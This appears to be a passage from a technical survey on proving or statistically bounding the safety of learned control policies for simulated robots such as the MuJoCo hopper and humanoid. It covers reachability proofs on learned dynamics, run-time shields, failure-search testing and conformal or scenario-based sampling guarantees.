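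The certificates cover only small sensor errors and short periods. Yang and colleagues trained against sensor errors of 0.05 or 0.075 but certified only errors of 1/255, which is 13 to 19 times smaller, because the boxes grow too quickly with larger errors. Even at 1/255, they could not get a good bound for the ant over ten steps or for the half-cheetah over 20, which in Gymnasium's timing are half a second and one second of a 50-second episode.

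The learned model adds a further weakness. The theorem behind CAROL says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true worst-case reward R satisfies

R ≥ R̂ − √(Var/(δN)) − (1 − (1 − δ_E)ᵀ) C.

Here R̂ is the computed average, Var is the variance of the certified totals, N is the number of sampled starts, and C is a constant. The model stays within its error limit ε_E at any one step with probability 1 − δ_E. Yang and colleagues set this probability to 0.9, so the chance that the model stays within the limit for ten steps in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and for 20 steps it is 12%. After ten steps, the last term is 65% of C. They plot R̂ as the certified reward, without subtracting either correction.

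The half-cheetah result is roughly a lower bound on the reward that a learned model of the robot earns over a short horizon, averaged over 25 sampled starts. The bound holds for every sensor error up to 1/255, as long as the model's own error stays within ε_E. It doesn't cover a full set of starts or rule out a fall, but it is still the closest result to a closed-loop certificate for a MuJoCo runner.

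### Safety proofs on learned dynamics

With small enough models, researchers have proved safety for every start in a set. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, replace the dynamics with a small ReLU network. Since the policy is also a network, running the closed loop for k steps amounts to evaluating one deep network, and a network verifier can bound its output. They train the policy and prove it safe at the same time:

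1. Start with a policy from ordinary safe reinforcement learning, and cut the set of starts into cells.
2. Bound the states that each cell can reach after one step. If any of them might be unsafe, retrain the policy with a penalty on the overlap.
3. Move on to two steps, then three, and so on up to K. Cells that came close to failing stay in the training data, so that the policy doesn't lose its earlier guarantees.
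4. If some cells still can't be verified at the end, train extra policies for them. When the system starts, it looks up which policy has been proved safe for its cell.

For long horizons, the verifier saves time by stopping every few steps, enclosing the reachable states in a box and restarting from that box. On lane following with a 20-step horizon, this cut the time for 20 rounds of training from 186 seconds to 25.

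| Task | State variables | ReLUs in the learned dynamics | Steps proved for all starts | Best of five other methods | Policies needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 16 | 80 | 8 | 1 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 4 | 20 | 50 | 13 | 2 |
| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 12 | 50 | 14 | 4 |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 12 | 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 32 | 15 | 4 | several |

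The lane-following row makes the advantage look larger than it is. The other methods also had 88.5% to 99.8% of the starting region verified for 80 steps, but a few difficult cells limited their proofs for the whole region to seven or eight steps. The quadrotor results are better evidence of an advantage, since three of the five other policies had no cells verified for 50 steps in the planar task with fixed obstacles.

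The system in the last row has as many state variables as the hopper. The theorem is that from every start in the box, the learned model, under the policy assigned to that start, avoids all five obstacles for 15 steps, or 0.3 seconds at 0.02 seconds per step. Simulations from ten million sampled starts found no failure in 500 steps, so the policy is probably safe for much longer than the proof can show. The theorem uses the 32-ReLU network as the dynamics and does not account for any difference between the network and a quadrotor.

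Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, avoid following the system step by step. They add normally distributed noise to a learned closed loop and look for a polynomial B that serves as a barrier function for random disturbances. It is at most η at every start, and its expected value may rise by up to β per step instead of never rising. The probability of staying safe for N steps is then at least

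1 − (η + βN).

With η = 0.01 and β = 0.00005, this gives a guarantee of 94% for 1,000 steps, the length of a hopper episode. The guarantee falls only linearly as the horizon grows. To find B, the method divides the safe set into regions, bounds the network by linear functions in each one, and solves a sum-of-squares problem. It handles networks with hundreds of units per layer, but the number of regions and the size of the polynomial grow with the number of state variables.

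### Reachable sets in 72 dimensions

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (Shen and Chou, 2026) handles the highest-dimensional systems. Its tool describes a reachable set by a matrix and an interval for the remaining error, in a format whose size stays fixed during the calculation. For 72 state variables, the matrix has about 5,000 entries, and keeping all the quadratic terms would add almost 200,000. The fixed format suits graphics cards. It also lets the policy and the dynamics share one representation, so the tool doesn't have to enclose the set in a new box when passing it between them.

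Their largest example is a swarm of six quadrotors, each drawn towards the centre of the swarm as if by a spring. The tool enclosed all states reachable over 100 steps, or two seconds, in about 0.2 seconds of computing time. In the position variables, the enclosure was on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 sampled trajectories. A robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables was harder. The enclosure of the arm's tip was 1.8 times as wide as the sampled spread in one direction and twice as wide in the other. Splitting the set of starting states into 512 pieces reduced these ratios to about 1.5 and 1.4.

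These tests measure how tight the enclosures are and don't prove a safety property. Still, the swarm has 72 variables, more than the humanoid's 47, and the computation took a fraction of a second. The swarm is easy for its size because its six members affect one another only through a mild pull, whereas a humanoid's limbs all act on the same torso.

Long horizons remain a problem. Shen and Chou extended the runs of a single quadrotor with a neural controller to five times their original length. The enclosure became infinitely large in 42% of cases, and splitting the set of starting states into eight pieces reduced this to 24%.

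One of Shen and Chou's tasks does involve contact. A robot pushes a T-shaped block across a table to a goal while keeping it out of a forbidden area. A network learns from random pushes how the block moves, and a planner compares possible sequences of pushes, penalising those whose reachable set is large or enters the forbidden area. The planner ran about ten times per second on a real robot arm. Each reachable set is computed for one planned sequence of pushes, starting near the current state, and Shen and Chou state that the guarantees apply to the learned dynamics. They list contact-rich dynamics as a remaining problem for their framework.

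### From the model back to the robot

A proof about a learned model says something about the simulator only if the two stay close. Let F be one step of the true closed loop and G one step of the learned one, both with the same policy. Suppose that F(s) and G(s) differ by at most e for every state s that matters, and that G stretches the distance between two states by a factor of at most L. If s(t) is the true state and ŝ(t) the model's, then

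‖s(t+1) − ŝ(t+1)‖ ≤ ‖F(s(t)) − G(s(t))‖ + ‖G(s(t)) − G(ŝ(t))‖ ≤ e + L ‖s(t) − ŝ(t)‖.

Starting from the same state, the error after T steps can therefore reach

e (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹).

The model's error grows in the same way as the error from a verifier's own enclosures. The table gives the sum in brackets, which is the largest possible ratio of the final error to e.

| L | 15 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
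|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 11 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 15 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1.02 | 17 | 312 | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1.1 | 32 | 1.4 × 10⁵ | 2 × 10⁴² |

Suppose that a proof on the model keeps the hopper's torso within 0.15 radians of upright. The limit is 0.2, so model error can add at most 0.05. If L = 0.95, e can be as large as 0.0025, however long the hopper runs. If L = 1.02, e has to be below 0.00016 for a proof over 100 steps and below 2.5 × 10⁻¹² for a full episode. No learned model is likely to be accurate enough for the full episode. Over 15 steps, L hardly matters, which is one reason proofs over few steps on learned models can look more transferable than they are.

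L is easier to establish than e, because G is made of networks and a verifier can bound its slope. The limit e has to hold for every state the robot might visit, including states missing from the training data, so tests on recorded steps can't establish it.

Contact makes this worse. Suppose two almost identical states lead to different foot velocities at the next step, −1.4 metres per second if the foot just misses the ground and 0 if it touches. A network with continuous outputs can't reproduce this jump, so it must be wrong by at least 0.7 metres per second on one side of the boundary. MuJoCo's soft contacts replace the jump with a steep slope. A network can fit that slope in principle, but only by being equally steep there, so a smaller e comes with a larger L. If the velocity changes by 1.4 metres per second over one centimetre of height, a height error of one millimetre causes a velocity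 error of 0.14 metres per second.

Using a single e for all states also makes the bound looser than necessary, because most steps involve no landing. Suppose the error is 0.05 at one landing in every 50 steps and 0.0001 at all other steps. With L = 0.95, each landing error shrinks to 8% of its size before the next landing, and the total error stays below 0.06. Using e = 0.05 for every step would give a bound of 1. So a proof could use a poor model of landing if the policy reliably corrects the error during the rest of the hop. This requires L to stay below 1 on average over a whole hop, including the landing, which none of the work above proves for a MuJoCo robot.

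### Easier proofs or easier systems?

One can read the results on learned models as progress towards MuJoCo. On this view, even if a robot's dynamics are complex, it's enough to train an accurate model that is easy to bound, together with a policy that keeps the model's reachable sets small. Wu and colleagues got from 4 steps to 15 on a 12-variable system this way. Shen and Chou found that training for small reachable sets made the sets much tighter and their models and controllers only slightly less accurate.

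CAROL offers the most relevant evidence for this view because it comes from the MuJoCo robots. To compare CAROL fairly with other methods, Yang and colleagues also certified the policies on five models trained separately, with data from random policies. CAROL's certified rewards on these models were only slightly worse than on the model trained together with the policy, so at least some of the structure that makes the bounds tight must be in the policy.

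A sceptic would object that these proofs are about an easier system than the original one. Wu and colleagues represent the planar quadrotor as a network with 12 ReLUs, and their theorems hold exactly for that network. Yang and colleagues used models of running robots and allowed for model error, but their bounds were no longer useful after 10 or 20 steps.

I find the sceptical reading stronger for running robots, because none of the long proofs cover contact-heavy tasks. That isn't an argument against learned models in general. A 200-step proof on a learned model of a hopper, with an error limit that also held at landing, would answer most of the sceptical case.

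### Overruling the policy at run time

Instead of proving that the learned policy is safe, one can let it act only when a safe way out remains. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) does this with a backup policy that takes over when necessary. In outline, the check before each action goes like this:

1. The learned policy proposes an action.
2. The monitor simulates that action, followed by the backup policy for a limited number of steps.
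3. If the simulated system gets to a region where the backup is known to keep it safe forever, without failing on the way, the real system takes the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, the backup policy acts instead.

The paper proves that the learned policy and the backup together never reach a failed state, provided the backup can bring the system to a safe region from where it starts. This holds because the system takes an action only after checking in simulation that the backup could still reach the safe region afterward. The learned policy on its own may be unsafe. The paper tests the method on cart-pole, where the backup can bring the pole to rest near upright. The part of the backup that gets the system to the safe region can itself be a learned policy, since the simulation checks what it does each time.

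*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020) also protects the system while it is still learning. A neural network normally chooses the actions, and a monitor hands control to a simpler policy, called a shield, when the network is about to do something forbidden. The monitor and the shield have a symbolic form that is easy to verify. Learning starts from a shield that is safe but performs poorly, and then repeats these steps:

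1. Add a neural network to the current shield, so that the combined policy can do more than the shield alone.
2. Improve the combined policy by gradient steps, with the monitor guarding against unsafe actions.
3. Train a new shield to imitate the improved policy, and have a verifier prove it safe.

Earlier methods fixed the set of safe policies before learning began. Here the shield improves along with the network, so it should interfere less often. The proof covers the monitor and the shield under the dynamics model given to the verifier, so it needs the same kind of equations as the other closed-loop proofs.

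Simulating the backup at run time looks more promising for MuJoCo. The simulator is deterministic and there is only one current state, so the monitor can run MuJoCo's contact code directly instead of bounding it. For the hopper, the backup could slow the robot down until it stands still. Checking one second of this would take 500 simulator steps for every action. It would then remain to prove that the backup keeps the hopper standing forever once it is close to rest. With the foot flat on the ground, the contact pattern would probably be the same in all states close to rest, which would avoid the switching that makes running so hard to verify.

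The drawback is that the backup limits how the robot can move. If the hopper can't stop safely from a fast run, the monitor will prevent it from running fast, even if the learned policy would have kept it upright. On a physical robot, sensors measure the state only to within some error, so the monitor would have to check a set of possible states and follow that set through every landing until the robot stands still.

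## What sampling can guarantee when proof is out of reach

Running a policy many times in MuJoCo doesn't require a formula for the contact forces or bounds on the solver, so it works for both cart-pole and the humanoid. The runs can give an upper bound on the probability that the robot falls, with a stated level of confidence, but they can't prove that it never falls.

### What n clean episodes show

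Let p be the probability that an episode with a randomly drawn start ends in failure. The probability that n independent episodes all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ,

which drops to 5% when np = ln 20 ≈ 3. If p were 3/n or more, n clean episodes in a row would happen at most 5% of the time. So after n clean episodes, one can conclude with 95% confidence that

p < 3/n.

A thousand hopper episodes without a failure put an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure probability, and a million lower it to 0.0003%. The bound doesn't depend on the number of state variables. Li and colleagues couldn't verify the certificate for a 12-variable quadrotor, but more than a million sampled starts all converged, which bounds the failure rate at about three in a million.

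Finding rare failures takes very large samples. König and colleagues found a cart-pole tree that failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starts, which puts its failure probability p at about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. A test of 1,000 episodes has a 0.012% chance of revealing the fault, and raising that chance to 95% takes 3/p, or about 25 million episodes. Because 12 is a small count, the number of episodes needed could be anywhere from about 14 to 48 million.

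In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tested a MuJoCo humanoid that has to stay standing. Random testing took about 110,000 episodes, or 77 hours, to find one fall, which is roughly 1,400 episodes an hour. At that rate, 25 million episodes would take two years. Running a thousand episodes in parallel at the same speed would cut that to about 18 hours. Tests of this size are feasible, since Uesato and colleagues ran 20 million humanoid episodes to measure the true failure rate.

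Most evaluations are much smaller. Training this humanoid took fewer than 300,000 episodes, and random testing would have needed more than that for a 95% chance of seeing a single fall. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a policy saved during training, 36 never failed in random tests, so the tests couldn't show which of the 36 was safest.

### Searching for failures

Falsification replaces random starts with a search for bad ones. Uesato and colleagues rely on the fact that earlier versions of a policy tend to fail more often than the final one, but in related ways:

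1. During training, record each start, the stage of training and whether the robot fell.
2. Train a network on these records to predict the chance of a fall from any given start.
3. Draw many starts from the task's usual distribution and pick the one with the highest predicted chance.
4. Run the finished policy from that start. If the robot stays up, draw a new batch and try again.

For the median of five humanoid policies, this search found a fall after 33 episodes on average. It took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours.

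The search picks dangerous starts more often than the task would, so its raw failure rate is too high. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by weighting each failure. If the search picks a start 100 times as often as the task would, a fall from there counts as a hundredth of a fall. With 15,000 episodes, the corrected estimate came within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, while random testing needed 510,000 episodes for the same accuracy. The method can still miss a kind of failure that earlier versions of the policy never had. The 3/n bound also doesn't apply when the search finds no failures, because its starts aren't random draws.

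Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave five search methods and random testing 12 hours each. The tasks included a simulated two-legged walker (not a MuJoCo robot) and a driving simulator in which the search could vary 63 numbers, including the route, the weather and the positions of other cars. To exclude impossible tests, they counted a failure only if a second, independently trained policy succeeded in the same situation. In driving, the best method found an average of 291 distinct failures, compared with 157 for random testing, though its results varied widely between runs. On the walker, it found 11,945, compared with 8,026 for random testing.

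The other four methods found fewer failures on the walker than random testing did, mostly because they took so long to choose each test. The walker fell in almost 2% of random episodes, so it hardly needed a clever search. Guided search probably matters more when failures are as rare as the humanoid's. Kang and colleagues also found that different methods discovered failures from almost entirely different starting conditions. One method may therefore miss most failures even if it finds many.

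The failures can still help repair the policy. *OneSteer* (2026) describes a controller that makes a humanoid imitate recorded motions. The controller failed on 537 of 7,884 training clips. Retraining it on 329 clips selected by a failure search raised its success rate on 110 held-out failures to 48%, compared with 35% after retraining on randomly chosen clips.

### Boxes that contain almost every run

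*Conformal prediction* turns a sample of errors into a safety margin with a guaranteed probability. Nath, Yin and Chou (2026), in *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators*, applied it to the MuJoCo hopper. In outline, their method works like this:

1. Train a network that converts the state into a longer list of numbers that changes almost linearly from step to step, and compute reachable boxes for this linear model.
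2. Run the closed loop in MuJoCo 100 times. For each run, record the largest gap between model and simulator at any step and in any variable, after scaling the variables to make them comparable.
3. For a 99% guarantee, take the largest of the 100 gaps.
4. Widen every box by that gap, converted back to each variable's own scale.

The guarantee follows from symmetry. If a new run comes from the same distribution as the other 100, it is as likely as any of them to have the largest gap of all 101. So its gap exceeds the margin with probability at most 1/101, and otherwise the run stays inside the widened boxes at every step. This holds even if the model is poor, because a poor model only widens the boxes.

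The hopper boxes cover 225 steps, or 1.8 seconds, and took 11 seconds to compute. All test runs stayed inside them. For a MuJoCo swimmer with 28 state variables, Nath and colleagues computed boxes for 400 steps with a 95% guarantee, and 99.5% of test runs stayed inside.

These are closed-loop results on MuJoCo's own dynamics, including the hopper's contacts, but they don't cover an ordinary learned policy. A policy trained by reinforcement learning produced the reference movements, and a separate tracking controller followed them. Staying in the boxes implies staying upright only if the boxes lie within the limits on height and tilt.

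The 99% is an average over all possible sets of 100 runs. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes this from a guarantee about the boxes actually computed. The 3/n calculation gives the second kind of guarantee. With 95% confidence, at most 3% of new runs will have a gap larger than the largest in the 100 runs sampled. Reducing the 3% to 1% takes about 300 runs.

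*Scenario optimisation* can do without a model of the robot. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, describe it as replacing an infinite family of constraints with a finite sample. For the hopper, it could work as follows:

1. Draw N starts and simulate an episode from each.
2. Find the smallest box that contains every state in every episode.
3. Count the numbers that define the box. With 12 state variables there are 24, an upper and a lower limit for each.
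4. Use N and this count to bound the probability that a new episode leaves the box.

The standard bound for such problems requires roughly 3,300 episodes to limit this probability to 1% with 95% confidence. Checking a limit fixed in advance, such as the hopper's minimum height, takes only 300. The box needs more episodes because it is fitted to the data.

### Most starts and every start

These methods limit the probability of leaving a set, but not how far outside it a run can go. Liu and colleagues ask how many samples it would take to find the whole reachable set, so that no part of it lies further than r from the estimate. In the worst case, the number grows in proportion to

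(e^{LT} R / r)ⁿ,

where n is now the number of state variables, R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the set of starts, T is the horizon and L limits how fast the dynamics can pull trajectories apart.

Their lower bound for 95% confidence is 720 samples with four variables, 280 million with 12 and 4 × 10¹² with 18, assuming that r is a tenth of R and the dynamics don't stretch distances. If distances can double over the horizon, the bound for 12 variables is 4,096 times as high.

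Liu and colleagues also tested this on robot arms simulated in MuJoCo. Based on their fitted trends, halving the error takes about 12 times as many samples for a two-link arm and 65 times as many for a four-link arm. Choosing the starts adversarially reduces these factors to about 7 and 23, but they still grow with dimension. Sampling therefore avoids exponential growth only when the aim is to cover most starts rather than all.

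On cart-pole, the failing starts make up about one eight-millionth of the starting box. If they formed a single scaled-down copy of the box, each side would be about 1.9% of the original length. A uniform random draw would almost never land in that region, but a machine that always started there would fail every time. A million eight-second episodes without a failure also provide no guarantee about what happens after eight seconds.

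Changing the policy invalidates the result, but *SPoRt* (2025) gives a bound on the new policy's failure probability if the policies choose actions at random. If the new policy makes no action more than α times as likely as the old one did, the bound grows by a factor of α at every step. With α = 1.01, a bound of 3 in a million becomes about 6% over 1,000 steps. For a policy without randomness, even a tiny change in the action makes this bound useless, so the testing has to start again.

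If a team keeps retraining and testing until a policy passes, the risk of a lucky pass grows with each attempt. When each version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 versions does so is 64%. The team can avoid this problem by testing the final policy on a fresh sample, or by requiring more clean episodes at each attempt.

The limit also applies only to the simulator that produced the episodes. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes policies trained in learned simulators to control a four-legged robot. At most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes ended in a fall, which would limit the failure probability to about 0.9% with 95% confidence. Outside the learned simulators, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. The training data contained no falls, so the simulators had never learned to predict them.

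### Whether a probability is enough

König and colleagues argue that no probabilistic guarantee is enough for safety-critical use, and that a high-risk system needs a formal proof for the policy it runs. Other researchers treat statistical guarantees as a legitimate way to assure safety. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) use conformal prediction to bound unknown dynamics at each step, then check safety within those bounds. They call the resulting probabilistic guarantees provable. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) use conformal prediction to decide when a learned backup policy should take over. They need it because a learned approximation of reachability has no guarantee by itself.

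Tabbara and Sibai also wrote a paper with Liu on the limits of sampling. The three argue that recovering the whole reachable set is arguably necessary in safety-critical settings, but show that the number of samples required can grow exponentially.

Part of the disagreement is about the alternative. König and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs require known dynamics and cover a limited horizon. With unknown dynamics, a proof has to depend on data or on assumptions about the system. The hopper's dynamics are known, but no closed-loop proof is available, so strictly requiring one would rule the policy out.

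If starts vary at random, engineers can compare a failure rate of one in eight million with other risks, such as a broken motor. If an attacker can choose the start, or the same unusual conditions recur every day, that rate is irrelevant, and the case for requiring a proof is much stronger.

Some acceptable failure rates are also too low to test on real machines. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company would have to drive 300 million miles without a crash to show with 95% confidence that crashes are rarer than one per 100 million miles, and it would have to start over after every change to the policy.
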